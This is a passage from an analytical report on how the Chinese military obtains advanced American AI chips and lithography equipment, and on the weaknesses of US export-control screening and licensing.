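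Four American companies, Nvidia, Xilinx (now part of AMD), Intel and Microsemi, designed nearly all of the 97 chips, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea made them. CSET found no orders for high-end AI chips from Chinese designers, such as Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon.

Seven Chinese companies supplied the chips to the military buyers. None of them was on the Entity List or the Military End-User List, so a seller that checked its customers against both would have found no match. The seller probably would not have broken any rule either, because CSET concluded that likely none of the 97 chips needed an export licence from the United States or any other government.

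The study is therefore good evidence that lists of users were not working, but not that chips were being smuggled. CSET expected a crackdown on particular suppliers to turn into "whack-a-mole" because plenty of other companies could replace them. It instead recommended controls based on the technical features of chips, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced such controls in October 2022.

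### Who supplies AI to the PLA

McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, covered a much wider range of goods. They collected 2,857 award notices from January 2023 to December 2024 for AI-related products and services, including language models, drones and simulators. They found candidate notices with a keyword search, then used a second set of keywords and, separately, an OpenAI model to check whether each notice concerned AI. A person decided when the two checks disagreed.

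In all, 1,560 organisations won at least one contract. The researchers looked up the 338 that won two or more, using company websites and business registrations, and sorted them into three groups. One group, "nontraditional vendors", consists of firms that do not describe themselves as state-owned.

| Group | Repeat winners | Contracts | Known value | Average value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
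| State-owned enterprises | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

(The figure of 410 is an estimate from the total value, the average value and the share of notices that gave no price.)

Nontraditional vendors won the most contracts, but these made up only about 26% of the known contract value, compared with 63% for state-owned enterprises. Few of the vendors and research institutions are under US sanctions, according to McFaul and colleagues.

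Some firms in the third group have close ties to the state. iFlytek Digital, which won 20 contracts, was a subsidiary of the speech-recognition company iFlytek until 2021, and iFlytek executives were its ultimate owners after the sale. iFlytek has been on the Entity List since 2019. Sichuan Tengden sold a combat drone to the PLA Rocket Force. A former deputy chief engineer of a state aircraft design institute founded the company, and two regional governments invested in it.

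### How far military-civil fusion reaches

Analysts disagree about how much China's military-civil fusion policy binds ordinary firms and universities. Some argue that it reaches so widely that distinguishing civilian from military buyers has little value. Brendan Mulvaney, who directs a US Air Force institute that studies China's aerospace sector, argues in The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* that restricting direct military sales may not be enough, because commercial distributors operate within the fusion system. Tyler Jost, a political scientist at Brown University, adds that the Communist Party has more control over universities than any American government has.

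The other view is that fusion is partly an aspiration. Chinese leaders have tried to bring the civilian and defence economies together since 1978, and McFaul and colleagues describe the results of recent procurement reforms as mixed. Private firms still face high barriers, especially for major weapons. Beihang University is one of seven universities known as the "Seven Sons of National Defence" because of their close defence ties. A Beihang graduate told The Wire China that military contracts were a small fraction of the university's work, and compared it to American universities where the Pentagon pays for classified projects.

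The supplier data suggest that military-civil fusion is happening in practice. More than 200 of the repeat winners were nontraditional vendors with under $10 million in registered capital, the sort of company the old procurement system kept out. Ordinary universities also won contracts. East China Normal University, which an Australian tracker of defence links rates as low risk, won five, including one for software that helps unmanned vehicles navigate.

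But the large contracts still went mostly to the old defence companies. McFaul and colleagues say it is unclear whether the fusion policy caused the newcomers' success. They found that all three groups won just over 60% of the contracts they bid for, and read this as a sign of real competition. That inference is shaky because the notices list at most three bidders, and the dataset includes purchases in which the PLA approached only one supplier.

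The firms also seem to have wanted the work, since 3,789 organisations bid and fewer than half won anything. CSET lists attractions including subsidies, better margins than in civilian sales, and access to later contracts that the PLA does not advertise. This looks more like an ordinary defence market than compulsion. Officials could still compel a firm that had never bid, but that would not appear in an award notice.

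CSET found that 72% of the PLA's repeat contract winners were nontraditional vendors, but a chip seller needs to know how likely an ordinary Chinese technology firm is to supply the PLA. If China had 10,000 firms doing comparable work, the 243 repeat winners would be 2.4% of them. If it had 2,000, they would be 12%. Including one-time winners and unpublished contracts would raise both figures by an unknown amount. Even at 12%, most such firms would have no visible military contract, but a seller could not easily ignore that share.

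### Tenders for restricted chips

Any PLA unit that has issued a tender for an Nvidia A100 since October 2022 was seeking a chip that BIS would almost certainly refuse to license. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) covers the longest period, from 2019 to 2025. WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese companies, analysed more than 3,800 military and government records and found over 540 that named a particular model of AI chip. The A100 appeared in 177 of them, and the A800, a substitute that Nvidia sold legally in China for about a year, appeared in 70. The newer H100 appeared in 58 and its substitute, the H800, in 17. Some of these records date from before the restrictions, so the totals do not measure evasion.

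The buyers came from every major branch of the PLA. WireScreen also mapped 374 suppliers, ranging from publicly listed companies to shell companies with one employee. One food trading firm became an AI chip distributor in a single day by changing its name.

A few tenders show what the buyer wanted the chips for. In January 2024 a military cyber unit in Beijing sought four servers with A100s and required them to run hashcat, a password-cracking program, according to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026). McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describe a PLA laboratory that requested sixteen H100s in May 2025 for use with two Chinese language models in research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling. These were among hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI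 hardware that the two researchers found between 2023 and 2026.

In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) reviewed more than 9,000 AI-related PLA tenders from 2023 and 2024. They suggest that publishing detailed tenders helps the PLA attract commercial firms from outside the traditional defence industry. Most of the projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system.

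Universities with military ties also buy restricted chips. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, found at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, in the contracts of Chinese universities and research institutes. In its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), C4ADS says the count covers 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026 and accuses the buyers of using their academic status to obscure military and intelligence links.

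The most detailed recent case is in *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026), a Reuters review of 26 procurement and corporate records. In October 2026, Northwestern Polytechnical University, another of the Seven Sons and on the Entity List since 2001, bought two H200s for 874,700 yuan ($123,000) from a little-known company in the same province. The chips were for the university's management school.

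McFaul and colleagues found that the same university had won 33 AI contracts from the PLA in 2023 and 2024, more than any of the other Seven Sons. The university as a whole almost certainly does military work, but someone may well be using the two chips to forecast retail demand. The licence requirement applies to an Entity List buyer either way, but anyone studying Chinese military capability would want to know whether the chips' use was military or commercial.

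These totals cannot be added up to estimate how many chips the PLA has. CSET and C4ADS counted chips, whereas WireScreen counted records, each of which might cover one chip or several hundred. The researchers also searched overlapping sets of public notices, so the same purchase may appear in more than one study.

### Why a tender does not prove delivery

The public notices cover a purchase from the buyer's request through bidding to the choice of a supplier. They don't record whether the supplier then found and delivered the chips. WireScreen's title describes the PLA as "acquiring" the chips, but The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* describes the same 540 cases as models the PLA "sought", which is closer to what the records can support.

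Some of these purchases failed. The Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, a military computing institute on the Entity List since 2019, had more trouble buying American hardware after the controls of 2022 and 2023, according to The New York Times. Some of its tenders fell through, and it had to repost them in another form. A researcher who counts both notices will record two attempts to buy a chip, even if the institute never received one. Effective controls could therefore increase the number of tenders, at least for a while.

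Some tenders name Nvidia chips, while others set a specification that an Nvidia chip would meet but another company's chip might meet too. The Wire China compared Nvidia's list of Chinese partners with procurement records and found that at least 23 partners had won bids since 2022 from buyers that were on the Entity List or had military ties. The records did not show that every deal included Nvidia products, and one partner, Shandong Yiran, said that none of its military sales did.

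Award notices are much better evidence than tenders. Baptista points out that Chinese law requires public procurement agencies to check that a supplier can fulfil an order before they announce the winner. John Costello, who wrote the WireScreen report, told The New York Times that the data show "directly and irrefutably" that American technology equips the Chinese military. The notices cannot prove that any particular chip reached the military, but suppliers are unlikely to have kept winning these contracts for years without delivering anything.

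### Purchases that the records miss

The public notices leave out all classified purchases, which presumably include the PLA's most sensitive projects, so the published sample probably leans towards cheap and experimental work. The contracts with known prices in McFaul and colleagues' dataset total $535.5 million over two years, roughly 0.1% of China's military spending in that period.

The tenders that Probasco and colleagues studied are no longer online, so other researchers cannot easily check the originals. Some records also conceal the buyer's name, which The Wire China treats as a sign that the buyer is a sensitive state organisation. If the number of published tenders for Nvidia chips fell next year, it would be hard to tell whether the PLA was buying fewer chips or had become more careful about what it published.

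The PLA buys many chips as parts of larger products. C4ADS found its 56 chips bundled into contracts worth millions of dollars, and counted only chips explicitly mentioned in the documents. WireScreen found military units requesting Nvidia chips inside servers from Chinese brands such as Sugon and Inspur, which makes the purchases look domestic. The PLA may also buy complete AI systems, such as software and servers for controlling drones, under contracts that don't name the processors, so a search for chip names would miss them.

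Rented computing is even harder to trace because nothing is shipped, though some rental contracts name the chips. In July 2024, a PLA unit asked for 10 million hours of supercomputer time and required the supplier to have Nvidia V100s or A100s, according to McFaul and Bresnick. WireScreen reports that the PLA's logistics force awarded a contract worth about $2.8 million for GPU time to Paratera, a Chinese company that sells computing from data centres.

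Renting can also be cheap. In January 2026, Northwestern Polytechnical's cybersecurity school paid 441,700 yuan to use a server with eight H200s for seven months, according to Baptista. The management school later paid about the same amount for each of its two chips. In April, another institute at the university rented at least 24 A100s to simulate structures and fluid flow. Engineers use such simulations for airliners and wind turbines as well as missiles. The records gave little information about where the rented servers were.

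### Whether the PLA wants or needs American chips

Nvidia has long argued that the Chinese military would avoid its products anyway. McFaul and Bresnick recount that Jensen Huang, as chief executive, said the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of security concerns and did not need them to build up its forces. A company spokesman, John Rizzo, told The New York Times that China had more than enough domestic chips for all its military applications, "with millions to spare". He added that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more, far more than the PLA's tenders requested.

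Huang's argument is wrong about what PLA units want. They have asked for Nvidia chips by name for years, before and after the restrictions, and the buyers include the cyber forces, which ought to worry most about hidden vulnerabilities. A few units may have wanted chips to take apart and study, a possibility The New York Times raises, but that would not explain the rental contracts.

Official policy favours Chinese products. Many of the tenders that McFaul and Bresnick read require domestic technology, and some suppliers that promoted Huawei's AI chips have won military contracts, whereas in 2020 CSET could not find any published orders for high-end Chinese AI chips. The Nvidia chips in Chinese-branded servers suggest that some units may be getting round China's preference for domestic technology as well as US export rules.

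The PLA's need for the chips is less certain. A US congressional commission concluded in November 2026 that Chinese AI chips still trailed those of Nvidia and AMD, according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026), but a slower chip may still be good enough for most military work. The strongest evidence of need is the trouble some buyers took. Costello says the military took about a year to adapt to the controls, lowering some of its technical requirements and finding new types of supplier. Buyers would have had little reason to do this if an equally good Chinese chip had been available, unless their existing software was difficult to move.

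Rizzo's comparison with clusters of 100,000 chips is relevant to training the largest models, but running a model takes far fewer chips. One of the models the PLA laboratory planned to use with its sixteen H100s has 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At two bytes each, the parameters take up 140 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two chips could hold the model and sixteen could run several copies at once.

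The PLA can also use AI models trained by civilian companies. McFaul and Bresnick found tenders for systems built on models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, including one to control groups of unmanned vehicles and another for psychological operations. DeepSeek trained its models on American-designed chips. The armed forces would benefit from DeepSeek's access to Nvidia chips even if no PLA unit owned one. An official who visited DeepSeek's data centre during training would have seen a civilian company building a general-purpose model.

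## What ownership records and export licence files show

Researchers who read PLA purchase notices already know the buyer is military and look for its suppliers. An exporter has to decide whether a buyer that describes itself as civilian is telling the truth, and most of the evidence comes from company registries and the buyer's own paperwork. Officials review much the same evidence when they consider a licence, and in November 2026 a congressional committee published some of their files.

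### How a seller screens a buyer

Suppose Heron Computing, an invented company in Beijing, orders 2,000 H200s. A careful seller would check Heron's name, shareholders, managers, address and stated use for the chips, and ask it to sign an end-user statement. If the sale needs a licence, an officer at BIS then checks much of the same information.

Software can compare Heron's name with the Entity List and the other lists in seconds, but it may miss a match if Heron uses a different English name from the listed one. A bigger problem is that it can't match a company that officials haven't listed yet. In July 2026 Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the Commerce Department had added no Chinese companies to an export control list since October. Reuters journalists Shepardson and Freifeld reported that this was the longest gap in more than a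 decade.

The seller can look up Heron's shareholders in China's company registry. If a shareholder is another company, the seller looks up that company's shareholders too, and so on up to individuals, a government body or a publicly traded company. The registry names the shareholders on paper, but does not show whether they hold the shares for someone else, or whether a lender or a large customer tells Heron what to do. A company in this chain may also be registered in an offshore jurisdiction that keeps its shareholder registers private.

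A company's managers can link it to a listed company when its shareholdings don't, for instance if Heron's director also runs a company on the Entity List. But many Chinese people share a name, especially in English spelling. The founders of the carmaker NIO and of Wise Road, a private equity firm on the Entity List, both go by Li Bin. The seller needs a second detail, such as a shared address or phone number, before treating two entries as the same person.

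A seller can easily check an address by sending someone to look. An empty office is suspicious, but companies often register at one address and work at another. A busy office doesn't prove much either, since a front company can rent desks.

The seller then asks what the chips are for and checks whether the answer fits the order. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 2,000 of them need about 1.4 megawatts, not counting cooling and the rest of the servers. If Heron cannot name a data centre with that much spare power, it probably intends to pass the chips on. If it can, the seller knows the chips have somewhere to run but still doesn't know what they will be used to compute.

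Many sellers also search a customer's website for words or pictures that suggest military work. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024) told BIS that "bad actors" had become skilled at removing such terms from their English pages, so sellers have to read the Chinese pages too.

Finally, Heron signs a statement that it will not use the chips for military purposes or pass them to anyone who will. The signature makes it harder for Heron to claim ignorance later, but a company that planned to divert the chips would also sign.

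These checks are less independent than they seem, because Heron chooses its own name, address, website and stated use. A well-prepared front company can pass several of them with one consistent story. The registry and the government lists are harder for Heron to influence, so the screening relies heavily on them.

A licensing officer has a little more information. Applications for AI chips must include a purchase order or an equivalent contract, according to a copy of the regulations on the website CustomsMobile. The document shows that a buyer exists and how many chips it wants. BIS can also consult other departments, including ones with access to intelligence.

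### The January 2026 conditions

The H200 licences are the best recent test of this kind of screening. In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, such as the H200 and AMD's MI325X.

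To qualify for this review, the exporter has to provide several things concerning the buyer:

- confirmation that the chips are not for a military or military-intelligence end use or end-user, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons, and that no party to the transaction is on the Entity List
- a description of how the buyer will screen its own customers, so that forbidden users do not get remote access
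- a list of intended remote users that are in China or seven other places, or whose ultimate parent company is
- if the buyer rents out computing, an assurance that it will not transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to undisclosed users without BIS's permission
- a description of the buyer's physical security.

Other conditions protect American customers. Exports of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the amount shipped for use in the United States, measured by total processing performance, and may not delay American orders. An independent laboratory must also test a sample from every shipment to confirm that the chips perform as the application describes.

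The rule is much stricter about checking the chip than about checking the buyer. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, test the chip there and have no financial stake in any party to the sale. No independent body has to examine the buyer, and the exporter gets the description of customer screening, and often the list of remote users, from the buyer. BIS says it will routinely confirm "relevant elements" of the certifications by any methods it thinks appropriate, which leaves open whether anyone visits.

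The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), which announced the rule, described the requirement as proof that the Chinese purchaser "has adopted export compliance procedures". In effect, Chinese cloud companies now do part of the screening for the US government. They may not screen thoroughly, because a company that turned away a Chinese military university on Washington's behalf might well get into trouble at home.

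In the example of the university laboratory that models hypersonic missiles, the cloud company would have to name the university if it was already an intended customer. If the university signed up a year later, it would not be on the list of customers. The exporter's confirmation that no military end-user will get remote access would still cover the university, but the exporter would have no obvious way of finding out that it had signed up.

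The rule also sets different review standards for the same company depending on where the chips will be used. BIS reviews an application to supply Alibaba with H200s on its merits if the data centre is in China, but starts from a presumption of denial if it is in Malaysia.

### The licence files

The public seldom learns how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies such rules. Its regulations keep information about licence applications confidential unless the Secretary of Commerce or the head of BIS approves its release. Congress can override this when secrecy would harm the national interest. On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published records of the H200 and MI325X applications in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) and called them the most detailed disclosure in the history of the export control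 law.

Companies had asked to sell 3,444,160 of these chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS had approved 879,868, under 21 applications, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). Almost 580,000 of the approved chips were Nvidia's, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Political Wire's *Officials Approved Sale of 580,000 Nvidia Chips to China* (2026), which leaves about 300,000 for AMD. The committee drew attention to four buyers on the Pentagon list:

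| Buyer | Chips approved | Share of all approved chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tencent and its subsidiaries | 150,000 | 17.0% |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 8.5% |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 4.9% |
| BYD | 4,000 | 0.5% |
| All four | 272,000 | 30.9% |

Companies on the Pentagon list account for over 30% of approvals for AI chip sales to China, but the records don't show how many chips each company received. In AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that these companies had received over 30% of the chips sent, and questioned whether the Commerce Department had carried out any serious security review.

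Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), citing Bloomberg Law, reports that some of the buyers joined the Pentagon list only after BIS had approved their licences. Officials can't be blamed for ignoring a designation that did not exist yet, but that explains at most the 122,000 chips approved for buyers other than Tencent. Tencent had been on the list since January 2025, so BIS approved a very large sale to a company that the Defense Department had already called a Chinese military company.

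The approval did not break the January rule, because a Pentagon listing does not disqualify a buyer under that rule. The exporter has to confirm that the buyer is not a military end-user as export law defines it, and the Pentagon uses a different test. Commerce and the Pentagon could therefore both have applied their own definitions correctly to Tencent. A BIS spokesperson said only that licensing decisions involve consultation among several agencies, which does not show whether BIS asked the Defense Department for the evidence behind the listing.

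BIS approved about 26% of the chips that companies requested. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, took this as a sign that officials were not approving everything "willy nilly". But the figure could mean that they rejected three-quarters of the buyers as too risky, or that they approved nearly all of them for smaller quantities. Nvidia applied in December 2025 to sell Tencent 445,000 H200s, and BIS approved at most about 150,000. This looks like a limit on volume, since an officer who thought Tencent would pass chips to the PLA would have had little reason to approve that many.

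According to the committee, Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every application. That rating may have been right for a large internet company with its own data centres. But because it was the same in every application, it could not help an officer decide which buyers needed a closer look.

Officials may also have rushed the approvals. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Meeks said the agency seemed to have approved licences "with little scrutiny". The Commerce Department replied that the January rule imposes significant additional security requirements on applicants. Nvidia said the process took more than half a year and that the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes.

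### Approved, not shipped

The records date from 11 May 2026 and list the approved licences as "approved, not shipped". Brookings' *Ball game's over* explains that Chinese companies had bought no H200s by mid-May because the Chinese government objected. In July, Kessler told the committee that shipments had begun but there had been "very few".

The number has grown since. Reuters later reported that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. In November, Nvidia said that the H200 and related chips had brought in $2.4 billion from China in one quarter. At a guessed price of $30,000 per chip, that would be 80,000 chips, or about 14% of the Nvidia chips that BIS had approved. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

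The 879,868 chips are therefore better evidence of which buyers US officials were willing to accept than of what China has gained. If Beijing had not objected, BIS's screening would have been the main safeguard for all of these chips.

### New Matrix and Maginfra

Journalists tested that screening by visiting two of the companies. Swanson, Huang and Bradsher (2026), in *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi*, a Turkish translation of their New York Times article, report that New Matrix's registered address, in a new industrial park on the north-western edge of Beijing, was a hollow grey shell with wires hanging from the ceiling in place of lights. The building's directory did not list New Matrix, and the park's management office had no record of it.

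The Commerce Department had approved New Matrix to build H200s into AI servers. The company was 17 months old, which puts its founding around June 2025, about six months before Trump allowed H200 sales to China. Chinese corporate records connect it to Wise Road, which the Commerce Department put on the Entity List in 2024. Two of New Matrix's main owners also appear in the records of companies connected to Wise Road and its founder, according to Times of AI's *NYT* (2026). Two analysts told the newspaper they believed New Matrix might be a front for firms associated with Wise Road. New Matrix did not respond to the newspaper.

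In September the newspaper had reported that Maginfra, another company approved to handle H200s, had an office that appeared unused. Analysts link Maginfra to Inspur, a server maker on the Entity List. The newspaper also found that other approved companies had ownership ties to Chinese military suppliers, naming Zhejiang Yindun Cloud Technology and Shanghai Jiatang.

Anyone in Beijing could verify the empty office and the registry entries. The analysts reasonably infer that New Matrix is a front, but it might do its assembly work elsewhere, and two investors can have interests in more than one company. No US agency has announced a finding against either firm. Brian Mast, the committee's chairman, called both "fake companies", while his committee's statement used the more cautious phrase "possible chip-smuggling fronts".

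If New Matrix does belong to Wise Road, someone has evaded a listing and the Commerce Department missed it. Ownership alone would not establish a connection to the Chinese armed forces, because the servers might still have gone to an ordinary internet company. To find out, investigators would need to know who paid New Matrix and where it sent the servers, and company registries don't record either.

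The January conditions may help explain how such a firm could pass review. The requirements on customer screening and physical security apply to the ultimate consignee, the company that finally receives the chips. A firm that only assembles servers along the way must not be on the Entity List, and New Matrix was not. If the final buyer was a well-known internet company, an officer could have found that buyer's paperwork in order and paid little attention to the assembler, even though chips are most likely to go missing while an intermediary has them.

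BIS told the newspaper that it carefully reviews all applications for national security risks. It also said it had imposed $324 million in penalties for export violations in 2025 and hired more than 90 enforcement officers in 2026. Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo repeated the company's argument that the PLA would be foolish to rely on American chips, and said Beijing had strictly limited imports of the H200. In their replies, neither BIS nor Rizzo explained who owns New Matrix or whether anyone visited it before the approval.

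### The 50 percent rule

The Entity List restrictions on Wise Road do not automatically extend to companies it has invested in. Before September 2025, a listing generally covered only the named company. A listed company could set up a subsidiary under a new name, and an exporter could legally sell to the subsidiary unless the exporter knew the goods would go to the parent.

BIS's affiliates rule closed this gap for about six weeks. It applied the owners' restrictions to any company at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed companies. BIS then suspended the rule during a trade truce with Beijing. Unless BIS extends the suspension beyond 10 January 2027, exporters will have to calculate these percentages for every customer with a listed owner.

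The calculation can be shown with Heron. Suppose a fund on the Entity List has invested in it, and the registry gives the following shareholdings:

- The fund owns 19% of Heron directly.
- A holding company owns another 30% of Heron, and the fund owns 60% of the holding company.
- The fund's founder, who is not on any list, personally owns 11%.
- Heron's engineers and some outside investors own the remaining 40%.

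The listed fund owns more than half of the holding company, so the rule treats the holding company as restricted and counts its whole stake in Heron. The total is 19% + 30% = 49%, one percentage point below the threshold. The founder's 11% does not count because the founder is not listed. The fund's restrictions would not apply to Heron, even though the fund, the holding company and the founder together have 60% of the votes and can choose who runs it.

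If the founder sold one percentage point to the fund, the total would reach 50% and the restrictions would apply. If the fund instead reduced its share of the holding company from 60% to 49%, the 30% stake would no longer count, and the total would fall from 49% to 19%. Even so, the fund might have almost as much influence over Heron as before.

A rule based on control would fit Heron better, but the seller would have to judge who really gives the orders, whereas it can calculate an ownership percentage from documents. BIS tried to limit the problem by advising exporters to treat a large minority stake as a red flag, so it would have expected a seller who found the 49% stake to look further.

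Even in force, the rule might not have applied to New Matrix. It would apply only if Wise Road or another listed company owned at least half of New Matrix, directly or through other companies. The records show that two of New Matrix's owners also appear in companies connected to Wise Road. If those owners are individuals who invest alongside the fund, their shares would not count, just as the founder's do not in the example.

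### Subsidiaries outside China

Guidance that BIS issued in May 2026 uses a different test. Exporters need a licence to sell advanced chips to a foreign subsidiary if its parent company is in China or another country under a US arms embargo, even if the parent is not on any list. The requirement therefore covers sales to the Singapore subsidiary of an ordinary Shanghai games developer, and the seller does not have to show any connection to the military.

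According to The Blaze's *America's most powerful AI superchips may be in China's hands*, the rules on who could buy the chips were "effectively unenforced" for a period before the guidance because the Trump administration withdrew a Biden-era framework without replacing it. McGuire wrote that Chinese companies had been buying the chips, "very likely at scale". Buyers do not have to return chips bought in that period. McGuire also pointed out that the guidance did not restore the requirement that chip manufacturers outside the United States verify who was ultimately behind an order. That check matters because TSMC has made AI chips for Huawei's shell companies.

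The seller still has to find out where a customer's parent company is headquartered, which is not always clear. In 2024 the Semiconductor Industry Association asked BIS to define "headquartered", either by the place of incorporation or by a broader test of a company's connections. Incorporation is easy to look up, but a Chinese founder can change it by registering a new parent company in Singapore. A test based on where the managers work would be harder to evade but also harder for a seller to apply. The definition now matters for rented computing too, because BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access depends on the customer's headquarters.

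### How much a seller can trace

The association also commented on the proposed controls on "military-support end users". BIS would have applied them to anyone whose activities "support" military end uses, but it did not define "support". The association asked whether the controls would cover a company that sold 99.9% of its products to consumers and 0.1% to a military buyer. It also asked about universities that train reserve officers and phone networks that carry both military and civilian data.

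The association also objected that the proposals as a whole would shift "an overwhelming burden" to private companies. It said that software could not do most of the research, and that company staff lack the training and access to intelligence that the work requires. Asking too many questions might also put employees in some countries at risk from their own governments. The association warned that cautious companies would give up legitimate customers while others would let too many sales through. It wanted BIS to apply the military-support controls only to companies named on a list, and to name only those with a "direct and explicit" relationship to the military.

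Liza Tobin, a former China director at the White House National Security Council, told The New York Times that she had "a ton of concerns" that neither the Commerce Department nor Nvidia was doing the due diligence needed to make sure that buyers followed the licence terms, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*. The visit to New Matrix supports her, because the reporters used corporate records and went to an address in Beijing, without needing access to intelligence.

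Both sides have a point, because how much a seller can check depends heavily on the size of the order. A company that sells laptops through shops can't investigate every buyer. But only 21 applications covered the approved H200 sales, and people familiar with the approvals told The New York Times that about two dozen Chinese firms had permission to buy or handle the chips. At $30,000 each, Tencent's 150,000 chips would cost $4.5 billion. Nvidia could afford to send someone to the address of every company in such a deal, and so could BIS. The association's objection is stronger when the link is deliberately hidden. A visit would not reveal a nominee shareholder or a classified contract, and an employee who asked about either might be in danger.

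A list would be easier for sellers to use, but it would have missed New Matrix, which did not exist when BIS listed Wise Road. A listing also does not always stop a sale. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that between 2018 and 2023, BIS approved 2,641 of the 3,934 applications that involved a Chinese party on the Entity List. The approved licences were worth about $335 billion, and those denied, revoked or returned were worth $545 billion.

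When it released those figures, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) argued that broader controls were "more durable and effective" than relying only on entity-specific controls and case-by-case reviews, but eighteen months later it chose case-by-case review for the H200.

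## What lithography sales records show

ASML sold 418 lithography machines worldwide in 2024, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Selling the Forges of the Future*. ASML's engineers install the machines, so the company nearly always knows which fabs it is supplying. Its sales records are therefore good evidence of which Chinese companies buy the machines, but they contain almost nothing about who buys the chips made with them.

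### The House committee's inquiry

The bipartisan committee published its findings in October 2025. Five toolmakers had given it sales data for 2022 to 2024 and part of 2025: Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research from the United States, ASML from the Netherlands, and Tokyo Electron from Japan. Together they hold an estimated 80–85% of the world market for chipmaking equipment. The data cover all types of equipment, as well as servicing. The committee assumed the companies' figures were accurate. It did not investigate whether any of the companies had broken the law and does not claim that they had.

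Chinese customers paid the five companies $38 billion in 2024, which was 39% of the companies' worldwide revenue and 66% more than in 2022. Some of the toolmakers told the committee that the increase came partly from backlogged orders. Customers elsewhere had cut their spending in 2023, so the toolmakers began shipping machines that Chinese fabs had ordered in 2021 and 2022.

State-owned firms accounted for 69% of the 2024 revenue from China. The committee counted a firm as state-owned if the Chinese government ultimately owned at least 50.1% of it. State ownership alone doesn't show a military link, because a city government may own a fab to support jobs and local industry, but it can show that firms are under common control. The Shenzhen city government owns two large equipment buyers, SwaySure and Pengxinxu (PST), through a company that also owns SiCarrier, a Chinese toolmaker with close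 ties to Huawei.

The committee's closest measure of a military link is whether a company is a "restricted entity", meaning that it is on the Entity List, the Pentagon list or a Treasury list that limits American investment, or is a known affiliate of a company that is. Eight companies were among the top 30 Chinese customers of each of the five toolmakers, and five of the eight were restricted: SMIC's Beijing company, the memory-chip maker YMTC, SwaySure, PST and SiEn (Qingdao).

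The committee's "restricted" category is only a rough proxy for "military", because a company counts if it is on any one list and the totals don't separate the reasons for listing. For example, BIS put YMTC on the Entity List in 2022 because it might pass American technology to Hikvision, which makes surveillance cameras, though YMTC is also on the Pentagon list.

The totals also depend heavily on the date of the list used. In 2024, the three American toolmakers sold $786 million of equipment to companies that were already restricted, Tokyo Electron sold $1.23 billion, and ASML sold $2.98 billion. These sales totaled about $5 billion, or roughly 13% of the five toolmakers' sales to China. The share is approximate because Applied Materials counted its customers differently. For the other four toolmakers, the share over 2022 to 2024 is 45% if it includes sales to companies that were added to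 a list later, up to February 2025. The two percentages cover different years and companies, but much of the gap probably comes from SwaySure, PST and SiEn, which were added to the Entity List only in December 2024.

Lam's sales changed the most. Companies already on a list provided 29% of its revenue from China in 2023 and 7% in 2024. The share from companies that were not yet on one, but would be by February 2025, rose from about 10% to about 52%. The committee suspects that the newer firms were taking the place of the restricted ones, and says Lam "may have" redirected its sales to them. The figures fit that explanation, but they would also fit if several new fabs had reached the stage of construction when fabs buy their equipment. Telling the two apart requires knowing what the new fabs made and for whom. For that, the committee relies on press reports that SwaySure, PST and SiEn belong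 to a hidden network of fabs working for Huawei.

The clearest result is that between 2022 and 2024, the American toolmakers' sales to already restricted customers fell by 56%, while those of ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled. The Entity List mostly doesn't bind the Dutch and Japanese companies, so a listing cut off some suppliers and left others free to sell.

### ASML's Chinese customers

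For lithography alone, the committee worked out China's share of the machines ASML sold each year:

| Type of machine | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immersion DUV | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography machines, including EUV | 29% | 44% | 59% |

China's share by revenue was 36% in 2024. ASML reported selling China no EUV machines, which are the most expensive, and this lowered the share. ASML's report rules out direct sales of EUV machines but not indirect ones. In June 2026 the US government raised suspicions that EUV technology had reached China. DutchNews.nl (2026) noted that the government had raised such suspicions before without producing evidence.

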